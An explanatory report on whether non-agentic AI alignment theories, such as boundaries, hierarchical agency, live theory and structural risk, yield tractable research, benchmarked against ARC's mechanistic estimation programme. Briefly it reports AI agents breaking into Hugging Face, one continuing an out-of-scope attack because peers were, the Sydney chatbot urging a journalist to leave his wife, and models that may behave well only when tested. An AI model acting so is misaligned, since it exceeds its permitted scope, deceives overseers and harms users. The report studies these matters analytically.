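# Whether non-agentic alignment theories have yielded tractable research agendas

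## What non-agentic alignment theories are

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave in accordance with human intentions or values. Most alignment research focuses on a single AI that pursues goals, and on how to make those goals match people's. Non-agentic alignment theories are accounts of AI safety that take something else as their basic unit, such as the skin or border around a living thing, a company together with its employees, or the market in which AI developers compete.

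### One AI with goals

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern to before the field existed, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. It is still unsettled whether a machine should follow a person's instructions, the intention behind them, or the person's preferences, interests or values. These can easily conflict. For example, someone who orders a tenth drink has given a clear instruction against their own interest.

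The standard alignment methods work on one model at a time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate the training feedback, and chain-of-thought monitoring looks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) class all three as methods designed for a single powerful AI. They grant that such methods would suit a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, first arrives as one system built by one institution, which could then test it, correct it and add safeguards. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) gives a simpler reason for the focus, which is that developers train and deploy single agents.

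### The objection

Some of what shapes the future is hard to describe as one agent with goals. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues this about markets in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In Critch's story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose ground. The automated companies trade more and more with each other until they need no human input, and eventually they use up resources that people need to live. Managers' jobs go first in one version of the story, engineers' jobs go first in another, and in a third the banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three versions end the same way because competitive pressure drives them, and it hardly matters which company takes which step. Aligning or shutting down one system would therefore not be enough to prevent this outcome. Because the stories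 are invented, they show that such an outcome is coherent but not how likely it is.

Groups of AIs raise a similar difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues describe a financial report that no single agent could produce: one agent finds the filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis and a fourth coordinates them. They argue that general intelligence might first appear in this patchwork form, and that testing any one member would miss it. Großmann adds that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective. *Artificial Organisations* reports reliable collective behaviour from individually unreliable AIs, achieved by controlling which of them can see what information. If both findings hold up, certifying each AI separately is neither necessary nor sufficient for the group to be safe.

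The two levels can be hard to separate, as a 2026 incident shows. AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and one of them, in a passage that Großmann quotes, identified the attack as out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The other agents' behaviour was clearly part of its reasoning. But because the agent had also identified the attack as out of scope, a defender of the usual view can fairly call this a failure of individual alignment that the other agents made worse.

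The people an AI is meant to be aligned with are not single agents either. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, discusses Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife. Most observers saw this as blatant misalignment. Kulveit doesn't dispute that, but points out that the journalist wanted a juicy story and got one, while Microsoft wanted an engaging chatbot and, presumably, no scandal. When wishes conflict and there is no rule for combining them, almost any behaviour is aligned with some of them.

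The best-known defence of the single-AI focus came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, in a comment on *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022), the post that introduced Kulveit's group. Yudkowsky held that the problem between "AI developers" and "one AI" is vastly harder and more lethal than any other, that skill in politics or institutions does not carry over to it, and that people drift to other problems because those look less unsolvable. Kulveit replied that this view assumes sudden jumps in capabilities. If capabilities grow continuously, Kulveit argued, no one system gets a decisive lead, politics and the economy change a great deal before AI becomes overwhelming, and safety depends on a whole ecosystem of systems. Another commenter who shared Yudkowsky's reaction denied that the disagreement was about continuity. That commenter had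 a point, because even in a gradual transition somebody has to make each powerful system do what its developers intend. Kulveit's objection is therefore a reason to study other problems as well as the single AI, but not to stop studying the single AI.

Großmann's argument also applies to collectives, since an aligned collective still has to deal with other institutions and changing incentives.

### Four bodies of work

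**Boundaries.** Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, proposed the boundary as a concept missing from utility theory, the mathematics of preference and choice. A boundary is the part of a living system that approximately separates its inside from its environment and carries influence in and out. Examples include cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Standard bargaining theories assume that each side has a fixed fallback if talks fail, but in practice the other side can threaten that fallback unless something protects it, as a home does for many people. Critch also sees human extinction from AI as a question of whether the boundaries around bodies, minds and territories hold. Kulveit objected that biologists and neuroscientists had stressed boundaries for decades, and Critch answered that the claim concerned economics and game theory. Some who took up the idea,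 such as Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, prefer the word "membranes" because readers tend to mistake a boundary for a social rule.

**Hierarchical agency** is a research programme that Kulveit's group, based at Charles University, set out in 2022. It studies cases where both a whole (the superagent) and its parts (the subagents) are usefully described as agents, as with a company and its employees. Game theory describes dealings between equals, such as two companies, and Kulveit wants an equally good theory of the relation between a company and the people in it. This is difficult because members of a cult, for example, approve of what they do, so comparing their preferences with the cult's reveals no conflict, even though they have lost much of their agency to it. Members of a well-functioning family, by contrast, gain by belonging. The programme bears on AI because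 corporations and states could gradually move their thinking from human brains to machines. Kulveit suspects that they treat people decently partly because they need them, and compares states that get their income from oil or diamonds and can neglect their citizens. Filan brought up Norway and Australia, which are resource-rich democracies. Kulveit replied that good institutions came first there, which is plausible but also makes the comparison harder to refute.

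**Live theory** is a proposal to carry insights between contexts by AI-assisted adaptation instead of by one fixed formalism. Sahil, a researcher who publishes under that one name, presented it in talks and posts from about 2024. The website of Groundless, the group that grew up around the idea, illustrates it with a mass email. Instead of a template with a slot for each first name, the sender writes a prompt, which a language model turns into a different letter for each guest. Sahil would do the same with theories, whose variables are in effect slots in a template. *Scaling what used not to scale*, a sympathetic introduction, concedes that live theory barely exists so far. Its example closest to safety is a developer whose AI assistant has lied to users. The developer gathers philosophy on deception, machine-learning research and perhaps the biology of mimicry into an "update prompt" that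 adapts to each user's setting, instead of retraining the assistant by one recipe.

**Structural risk** is harm that arises from how AI shapes, and is shaped by, incentives and institutions. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) were writing for policymakers, who commonly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, labels that describe only the last step in a chain of causes. Their clearest example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed the vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they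 would have faced the same pressure.

### The word "agent"

The label "non-agentic" fits some of these four better than others, and it fits Critch's work best. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the more mathematical sequel, Critch avoids the word "agent" because living systems are often not very agentic. A person dozing on a sofa pursues no goal worth modelling but still has a skin, and a country whose government is divided has no settled goal but still has a border.

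Kulveit, by contrast, counts more things as agents. The usage comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains what a thing does by what it wants. For Kulveit, an agent is anything that this stance describes briefly and well, as "the cat is chasing the mouse" replaces an enormous physical description. By that standard a firm can be an agent, and so can a department within it or one of the competing desires in a single mind. A commenter on the group's announcement argued that a small three-layer neural network that learns from rewards can be called one agent or three agents passing messages, and the training runs identically either way. The number of agents then depends on which description is useful, and the verdict on safety may depend on it too. The research outline *a phylogeny of agents* describes a hypothetical fully automated firm that looks aligned when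 treated as a market and misaligned when treated as a single maximiser, or the reverse.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "agency" in yet another sense, from social science, where it is the counterpart of "structure". They ask whether the risk would fall much if one person or organisation behaved differently. If not, they look at the conditions everyone faces, as one might ask what made a slope so steep instead of which skier set off the avalanche. The engineers and executives in their account are ordinary agents with ordinary goals. The word matters least to Sahil, whose main contrast in live theory is between AI as a single dominant mind and AI as infrastructure, cheap and present everywhere, like Wi-Fi.

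The difference between agentic and non-agentic theories is partly one of terminology. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues regardless of who carries out its steps. For example, if one person in a group walking to a restaurant gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Critch notes that such a process could be defined as an agent made of agents, which is close to what Kulveit means by a superagent, but declines to do so because it would confuse more than it helped. The choice of term still affects what researchers study. Those who call a company an agent will study its goals and how it treats its members, while those who call it a process will look for the feedback that keeps it on course, such as competition, and for ways to weaken that feedback. Critch thinks both views are needed and compares them to chemistry and biology as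 descriptions of the same body.

### Markov blankets

The mathematics behind boundaries begins with conditional independence. Two variables are independent if learning one gives you no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one gives you no further information about the other, even if they are related overall. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on either side of it independent.

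Three variables are enough to show it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a short exposition of Critch's idea, uses a human, an environment and the boundary between them. Let the environment *E* be the weather, cold or mild with equal chance. Let the boundary *B* be the nerves in the skin, which signal cold on 90% of cold days and 10% of mild ones. Let the inside *V* be whether the person shivers, which happens 80% of the time when the nerves signal cold and 10% of the time when they do not. All the numbers are invented. On a cold day the chance of shivering is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. On a mild day it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%. So the weather tells you a good deal about the shivering. But suppose you already know that the nerves are signalling cold. The chance is then 80% whatever the weather, and a forecast adds nothing. In symbols,

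$$P(V, E \mid B) = P(V \mid B)\,P(E \mid B),$$

and *B* is a Markov blanket between *V* and *E*.

Real skin is an imperfect boundary. If the person also breathes in cold air, which chills the body without passing through the skin, the chance of shivering given a cold signal from the skin might be 90% on cold days and 80% on mild ones. The weather then helps predict shivering even when the skin's signal is known, so the blanket holds only approximately. Critch calls this inward leakage infiltration. Outward leakage is exfiltration, as when a scanner reads a thought its owner never chose to express. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket", where "directed" means that some parts, like the senses, carry influence inward and others, like the muscles, carry it outward.

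In a Markov chain, the present is also a blanket between the past and the future, because the two are independent given the present. Whether a set of variables forms a blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes. The definition does not involve goals, so the concept suits someone who wants to describe living things without calling them agents.

### Whether a formalism is the goal

Researchers in all four bodies of work argue that a system can do harm even when no single part of it is defective, and they look for the cause in how the parts relate to each other or to their surroundings. They also noticed the similarities between their work. Critch counts structural risk among the successes of agent-agnostic thinking, but complains that Zwetsloot and Dafoe say little about the feedback loops that keep bad structures in place. Kulveit's group listed Critch's earlier work with David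 Krueger among the work most similar to its own.

Critch and Kulveit both want a mathematical theory, but they disagree about what to base it on. Critch wants to define boundaries in terms of information and causation, partly because parties who share no values could still agree on whether someone had crossed one. Critch suspects there is a theorem here, but calls this speculation. Kulveit takes game theory and Claude Shannon's information theory as examples to follow. Each gave exact form to something people had thought too vague for mathematics. Kulveit argues that without a formalism we cannot even state what we want from a powerful institution that no longer needs people. Kulveit draws on active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains act to make their predictions come true, but finds its wider ambitions perhaps too bold. Critch arrives at nearly the same diagram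 of inside, blanket and outside, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that organisms minimise anything, since many settle for what is good enough.

Live theory rejects the goal of a single, fixed formalism. According to Groundless, nobody can give a single formalism for deception, and formal verification will not keep pace with deceivers who adapt. *scaling what used not to scale* denies that live theory is a framework or a method, since that would make it another fixed system. The claim that deception has no single formalism has some force, because a definition that fits a forged email may well miss a misleading silence. Narrower definitions may still be useful, though, just as a bank can check a signature without a general theory of fraud.

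Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for social scientists and historians, who have long studied how wars and segregation can come about without anyone wanting them, and for norms and institutions that change everyone's incentives. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly derives seven design principles for populations of AI agents from political economy, social epistemology and the study of organisations. Mathematics could still play a part, since Critch treats preventing dangerous processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested parties to a chosen result. But an explanation of why Uber's engineers switched off a brake can be checked against investigators' reports without any mathematics.

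## How to judge whether a theoretical agenda is tractable

A tractable research agenda is a set of problems that people outside the founding group can work on, with ways to tell whether an answer is right. Few theories meet that description in their first years, and alignment has no agreed standard for judging how close a theory is to meeting it. The five tests below are this report's own. They help judge whether more work on a theory is likely to be productive, not whether the theory is true.

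### The five tests

**A stated problem** is a question whose answer a competent outsider would recognise. One example is "Estimate this network's average output to within one per cent, without running it." "Understand how neural networks deceive people" is only a topic, because people could work on it for years without agreeing on whether they had made progress. A stated problem need not be mathematical, as the question about Uber's brake shows. Lists of research directions and workshops are not stated problems, though they are easy to mistake for them. Two people can attend the same workshop and then work on different questions without noticing.

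**A definition or measure that can be applied** gives two people the same verdict when they use it separately on a case neither chose. A formula fails this test if nobody can compute its terms. A measure that is easy to compute may still be worthless, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates with a combination lock. Someone who has learned nothing about the lock can guess that a random combination has no chance of opening it. If one combination in a million works, the squared error of that guess is only 10⁻¹².

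**A result that could have come out otherwise** comes from an experiment that might have failed, or from a proof whose assumptions did not already contain the conclusion. Examples that the theorist picked because they fit the theory do not count. Critch's stories about automated companies all end badly, for instance, but they do not count because Critch chose the endings. A negative result passes this test, and a funder should welcome one because it shows that the theory is definite enough to be wrong.

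**Use by outsiders** means that someone the founders neither employ nor supervise has used the idea to get something they wanted, or has corrected it. Forum votes, polite citations and a respected supporter show only that people find the idea interesting. The test matters because much of a young theory is known only to its founders. Until others can work with the theory, it grows only as fast as the founders can explain it in person.

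**A changed decision about AI** means that, because of the work, a developer trained, tested or withheld a system differently, or a government changed a rule. A meeting with officials doesn't count. For most theories this comes last, so its absence is weak evidence that a young agenda is intractable. A vague idea can also change a decision before anyone knows whether it is right.

### A benchmark for the Alignment Research Center

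The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, tries to predict what a neural network will do from its internal structure. Its work is a good case for trying the tests because it started from theory, its early problems were hard to define precisely, and a former employee has criticised it in detail. It is not a non-agentic theory, though, since ARC studies individual AI models.

ARC used to work largely by elimination. According to *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, the group's own summary, its researchers rejected any alignment algorithm if they could imagine a plausible way for it to fail. This let them consider many ideas on paper, but they risked missing methods that exploit some feature of real networks. They planned to define "explanation" precisely, find explanations for what models do, and check whether a given behaviour has the usual explanation. In *Can we efficiently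 explain model behaviors?*, ARC admitted that it had "no simple intuitive story" for why finding these explanations should be tractable. The group also had no benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough, as its researcher Eric Neyman later wrote in *Competing with sampling* (2025).

ARC then chose random sampling as its benchmark. Suppose a developer has a program that recognises catastrophic actions and wants to know how often a model would take one. Random sampling means giving the model random inputs and counting the catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, nobody can run enough of them. But if someone can see from the model's structure that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, about three million samples are enough to estimate the three chances, which multiply to 10⁻¹⁸.

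ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure always lets you do at least as well as sampling for the same computing time. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ picks out a question about the network and $x$ is a random input. The principle holds that every network design has an estimator $G$, and every setting of $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than $\theta$ itself, such that for any error tolerance $\varepsilon$

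$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

while $G$ takes about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The right-hand side is the error to expect from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for instance, $G$ gets the time of ten thousand runs, and its average squared error may be at most a ten-thousandth of the output's variance.

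A first version of the principle lacked the question $c$, so $\pi$ could contain the right answer for $G$ to copy. Adding $c$ fixes this. An explanation of limited length cannot hold the answers to every question, so it has to describe how the network works.

The principle also requires $G$ to be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose an explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network then outputs 1 on a hundred inputs in a row. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the hundred ones but keeps an average estimate of 0 for all the other inputs until it gets a better explanation.

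### What the benchmark produced

The principle gave ARC a supply of narrower problems. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies on the right side of every one of several random planes. Others are to estimate the permanent of a matrix of random plus and minus ones, or the average output of a network with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account of the agenda by an ARC researcher, suggests giving academics problems that match their expertise, such as transformers for one and Turing machines for another. Academics can work on these problems without having an opinion about AI risk, and anyone can judge a solution by its error for a given amount of computation. This part of ARC's agenda therefore passes the first two tests.

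*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) solves the random-network problem for wide networks of fixed depth. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer feeds the next.) The method starts with the probability distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, instead of running individual inputs through the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the covariances, and higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For a network with $n$ units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width of the network. The proof assumes that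 the nonlinear step in each layer is a polynomial, but the experiments used the more usual kind.

Those experiments could have shown the method failing, and in some cases they did. The researchers compared their estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. On networks 256 units wide, the best versions of their method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. When the researchers removed two corrections that their error analysis called for, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider, as the analysis predicted. They also trained a small network using their estimates instead of samples, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

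The result most relevant to safety is about estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much compute as about 5,700 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same compute would almost never produce such an event. In an earlier ARC paper on rare events, a method inspired by the group's ideas did worse than the baseline. That failure still stands, because the new result covers only random networks, but ARC clearly passes the third test.

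Outsiders have also joined in, through a public contest ARC set up to improve on its estimates for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes. One participant's survey, jamesrahenry's *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own. Almost none of the 864 came with a write-up, because the main prizes reward scores. It is therefore well established that many people can work on the problem, but ARC may learn less from them than one would expect from their number.

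*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entry from the contest's second phase, improved on the baseline by about a quarter by combining two estimates. It gave a weight of 75% to a structural estimate and 25% to a refined form of random sampling designed to reduce chance error. Mechanistic methods are supposed to avoid sampling, but the term "mechanistic" is undefined and the score measures only accuracy and compute. If ARC wants outsiders to produce mechanistic methods in particular, it will have to say more precisely what counts as one.

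ARC has not yet passed the fifth test. No developer trains or checks a frontier model this way, and ARC says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it is "a long way" from doing so. The method works because random networks depart from a bell curve in predictable ways, but training can make a particular, complicated departure matter a great deal. ARC hopes to build an explanation of those departures step by step as training proceeds. It compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the second step to be much harder. The models in *AlgZoo*, its collection of practice cases, have fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with trillions in the largest current models, and even these small models have not yet been explained.

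### Matolcsi's criticisms

David Matolcsi, a mathematician, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, before the group adopted its benchmark, and left convinced that the agenda would fail. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls trying to explain the research to friends. ARC wanted to estimate rare probabilities only "as well as the model knows", and when a friend asked what that meant, Matolcsi had no answer. Nor could Matolcsi say what it meant for an argument to explain a behaviour, or what sort of mathematical object such an argument was. A colleague replied that these were finer details, several layers down in the debate, but Matolcsi answered that outsiders usually reached them within minutes. Matolcsi's objection is the stronger one, because the meaning of "explanation" is central to a project that looks for explanations.

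In the longer critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi asks which facts about a model need explaining. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and there is no deeper reason inside the network. But if ARC can leave that fact unexplained because it is a regularity in the data, it might also leave unexplained the fact that a model behaves well whenever someone tests it, even though that behavior could be deceptive.

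Matolcsi also worried about wasted effort, since ARC had no way of directing its automatic search for explanations. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. The search might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never get to the question of whether the model is lying.

In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC answered both points in a comment on Matolcsi's post. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. For example, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess-playing model's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing the games. Only facts about outside data can go unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest set of such facts. That allows "Obama follows Barack" but rules out "This model always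 behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. As for effort, the search is now for a single explanation of the network's structure, roughly as long as the network's list of parameters, so it no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain. The estimator handles unstructured details in whatever time it spends on each question.

These answers mostly replace the agenda that Matolcsi criticised instead of defending it. They are much clearer and also more ambitious, but the commenter concedes that they move the difficulty to earlier steps. Matolcsi no longer followed ARC's work closely enough to argue. Some of the original complaint still stands. ARC once hoped to detect when a model gives good-looking answers for the wrong reasons, but the *Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture. It also says that ARC does not fully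 understand any non-trivial example of the problem of finding structure in trained networks.

It is now possible to see whether ARC is failing. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the group in 2026, estimates in *Returning to ARC* that it has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a good chance that the group will know within six to twelve months. A funder can therefore set a date to check for failure, which nobody could have done with the plan that Matolcsi was trying to explain to friends.

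### The dispute over vagueness

Many researchers would take this history as a lesson against vague theories, because supporters of a claim can't learn anything from observations if none could count against it. Matolcsi reports spending most of those fifteen months asking variations of the same three questions. The answers sounded convincing at the time, but Matolcsi could never reproduce them afterwards and still cannot tell whether the theory was unsound or just too difficult for Matolcsi to understand. A funder reading proposals has little chance of finding out when a mathematician with daily access to the founders could not.

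Defenders of slower, looser work reply that an exact statement can still be a bad one, and that people who formalise too early get stuck with the wrong concepts. Live theory goes much further and rejects fixed definitions altogether. The first version of the matching sampling principle was nearly exact, yet a copied answer would have satisfied it. Defenders also argue that people choose problems that are easy to formalise and neglect harder questions about alignment. For example, ARC assumes a program that recognises catastrophes, which makes estimating how often it fires a clean mathematical problem. But the assumption skips much of what is difficult about alignment, such as telling manipulation from honest persuasion. The *Mike's-Eye View* calls the question of what AI should be aligned to the most neglected part of the agenda. Meanwhile, hundreds of people have been competing on problems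 about random networks, which have no practical use.

Surveys of the field have the same bias. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tries to include early-stage work but says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper on. A funder who relies on such a survey will underrate ideas that are still unclear, including some that deserve patience. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents, called a 2025 post *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. A field that fits that title has particular trouble with the third test, because neither a proof nor an experiment will settle whether it has picked the right concepts.

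ARC's record partly supports both sides. ARC developed the basic method behind the random-network result in 2022, before it had a benchmark, so it did produce a good idea while its goals were vague. But it found the details that make the method accurate only after it set out to beat sampling in 2025, and it says it would not have found them otherwise. The principle also guided this work while one of its three requirements was still undefined, so complete exactness was not necessary. Someone could spot the flaw in the first version because the rest of the statement was precise, whereas a goal like "understand the network's structure" would have hidden the same problem indefinitely.

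The case for patience with a theoretical agenda is strongest when the group pursuing it can name a narrower question that it hopes to state exactly, and can say roughly when it expects to do so. The case is much weaker when the group has given the same explanations for years and newcomers still cannot repeat them.

### When proofs are cheap

Until recently, stating a conjecture exactly was only the start of the expense, because proving or refuting it could take experts decades. That changed in 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous open problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps made of polynomials. Such a map has a determinant that measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse made of polynomials, and so can never send two points to the same place.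 As Smithsonian magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Fable, posted a counterexample on July 20:

$$\begin{aligned}(x,y,z)\mapsto\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), which a reader can check by hand. Several mathematicians independently verified the counterexample. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem to Alpöge, and its statement had been precise for generations.

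Most alignment theories have no such statements. An AI system can work on a conjecture about boundaries or superagents only after someone has written it down, and choosing what to write takes judgement that skill at proving theorems doesn't provide. MATS, a fellowship programme for new alignment researchers, warns applicants to one theory project that someone with great mathematical depth but no philosophy may struggle to see which theorems are useful. The historian of computing Rodrigo Ochigame told The Washington Post (2026) that mathematicians might come to spend more of their effort on research directions and definitions.

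Sequent, a nonprofit announced in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, has built its plans around this change. Its founders argue that AI companies' safety methods are mostly reactive. They say the methods work, but nobody has a principled account of when they will stop working, so they cannot justify confidence before a company trains a superintelligent system. Sequent hopes to justify that confidence in advance. One way would be a better science of how networks learn. Another is what it calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if it runs for long enough on enough data. Sequent plans to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to them. It does not expect to prove it for neural networks themselves.

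The founders also think theory makes research easier to automate. AI systems can produce apparent advances faster than people can check them, and a theory gives researchers a way besides experiment to reject the bad ones. "A proof is worth a thousand experiments", the founders write, and the hardest part of mathematics "may be choosing good definitions".

The argument is plausible, but a proof filters out errors only if the theorem captures what people were worried about. Sequent accepts this, describing its own theories and proofs as toys that will always need experiments beside them, and it is not confident that automation will work in time. It also says that no existing theory nonprofit has yet affected how companies train their largest models, so by its own account no theory nonprofit has passed the fifth test. These admissions are more credible than its optimism because the announcement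 is partly an appeal for staff and money.

Being able to prove theorems quickly changes what counts as evidence under the tests. When a theorem took a good mathematician a year to prove, the proof showed that someone capable had thought the question was worth a year of work. If an AI system produces the proof in an afternoon, it no longer shows this, and an agenda could produce many correct theorems that nobody needs. But a precise conjecture that remains unresolved after many quick attempts to prove or refute it is more informative than it used to be, because it is less likely that nobody has tried.

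The objection to early formalisation is also somewhat weaker now. A researcher can write down a rough definition, have an AI system look for trivial ways to satisfy it, such as an explanation that just contains the answer, and drop the definition the same day if it finds any. People get stuck with bad concepts partly because replacing them has taken so much work.

Of the four bodies of work, boundaries and hierarchical agency stand to benefit most, because Critch and Kulveit want theorems. Structural risk stands to benefit least, since its evidence comes mostly from documents and witnesses.

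## Boundaries: whether the definition can be applied

In Part 3a, Critch tries to define an approximate directed Markov blanket precisely. He adds a condition for living systems, that the boundary and the insides, or viscera, must together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. According to the sequel, *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), outsiders can often observe a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables". Applying the definition depends on whether anyone could do this counting.

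### Infiltration and exfiltration

The definition starts by modeling the whole world as a Markov chain. $W_t$ is the world's complete state at time $t$, and a fixed rule gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state. The rule and a starting distribution together determine $\phi$, the probability distribution over entire histories.

Critch then divides each state into four components. The viscera $V$ are the inside. The active boundary $A$ consists of features that the viscera mainly control, such as the position of a hand. The passive boundary $P$ consists of features that the outside mainly controls, such as the light falling on a retina. The environment $E$ is everything else. Together the four must account for everything in $W$ without counting anything twice, but they need not be separate regions of space.

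If the boundary is perfect, $E$ never directly affects the next state of $V$ or $A$, and $V$ never directly affects the next state of $P$ or $E$. All influence goes in through perception and out through action. Critch measures how far a real system falls short of this with conditional mutual information, which Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, write as

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{x,y,z}P(x,y,z)\,\log\frac{P(x,y\mid z)}{P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid z)}.$$

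With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. Critch's two measures are

$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi)=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\,\big|\,V_t,A_t,P_t\big),$$

$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi)=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t\,\big|\,A_t,P_t,E_t\big).$$

Infiltration is how much better you could predict a person's next inner state and action if you knew the state of the environment in addition to their current inner state, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is how much better you could predict what happens outside the person if you also knew their inner state.

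"Agg" stands for a way of combining scores from different times, and Critch leaves open whether to use an average, a discounted average or the maximum. The choice can change the result. In an eighty-year life divided into seconds, a single second with one bit of infiltration adds less than a billionth of a bit to the average, but it makes the maximum at least one bit.

### The decision rule

The last part of the definition concerns decisions. Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$ and returns probabilities for $V_{t+1}$ and $A_{t+1}$. It could be a neural network, or a procedure that settles for the first acceptable option. The rule does not use $E_t$, though the true probabilities may depend on it. The description error is the gap between the rule's probabilities and the true ones. One way to measure it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average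 extra surprise from predicting with the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones.

If a rule has no description error, there is no infiltration. Such a rule gives the right probabilities in every state of the environment, and those probabilities cannot depend on $E_t$ because $E_t$ is not among the rule's inputs. The reverse does not hold, because the rule for a perfectly sealed system can still be wrong. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of error, a rule's average error at each step equals, by a standard identity, the infiltration at that step plus a penalty for the rule's own mistakes. Infiltration is then the error that even the best rule cannot remove.

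To survive, in Critch's sense, a system must make choices that keep its decision rule a good description of it later. Survival also depends on the environment, so Critch pairs the decision rule with a "situation rule". This second rule predicts $P_{t+1}$ and $E_{t+1}$ without using the viscera as input, and it is exact only when exfiltration is zero.

The definition also fits nonliving things, such as rocks. Sunlight reaches the inside of a rock only through its surface, and the rule "stay much as you are" describes the rock well and helps to keep it a rock. Excluding rocks would require restricting which functions count as decisions, and Critch deliberately leaves that choice open.

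### An example with one bit

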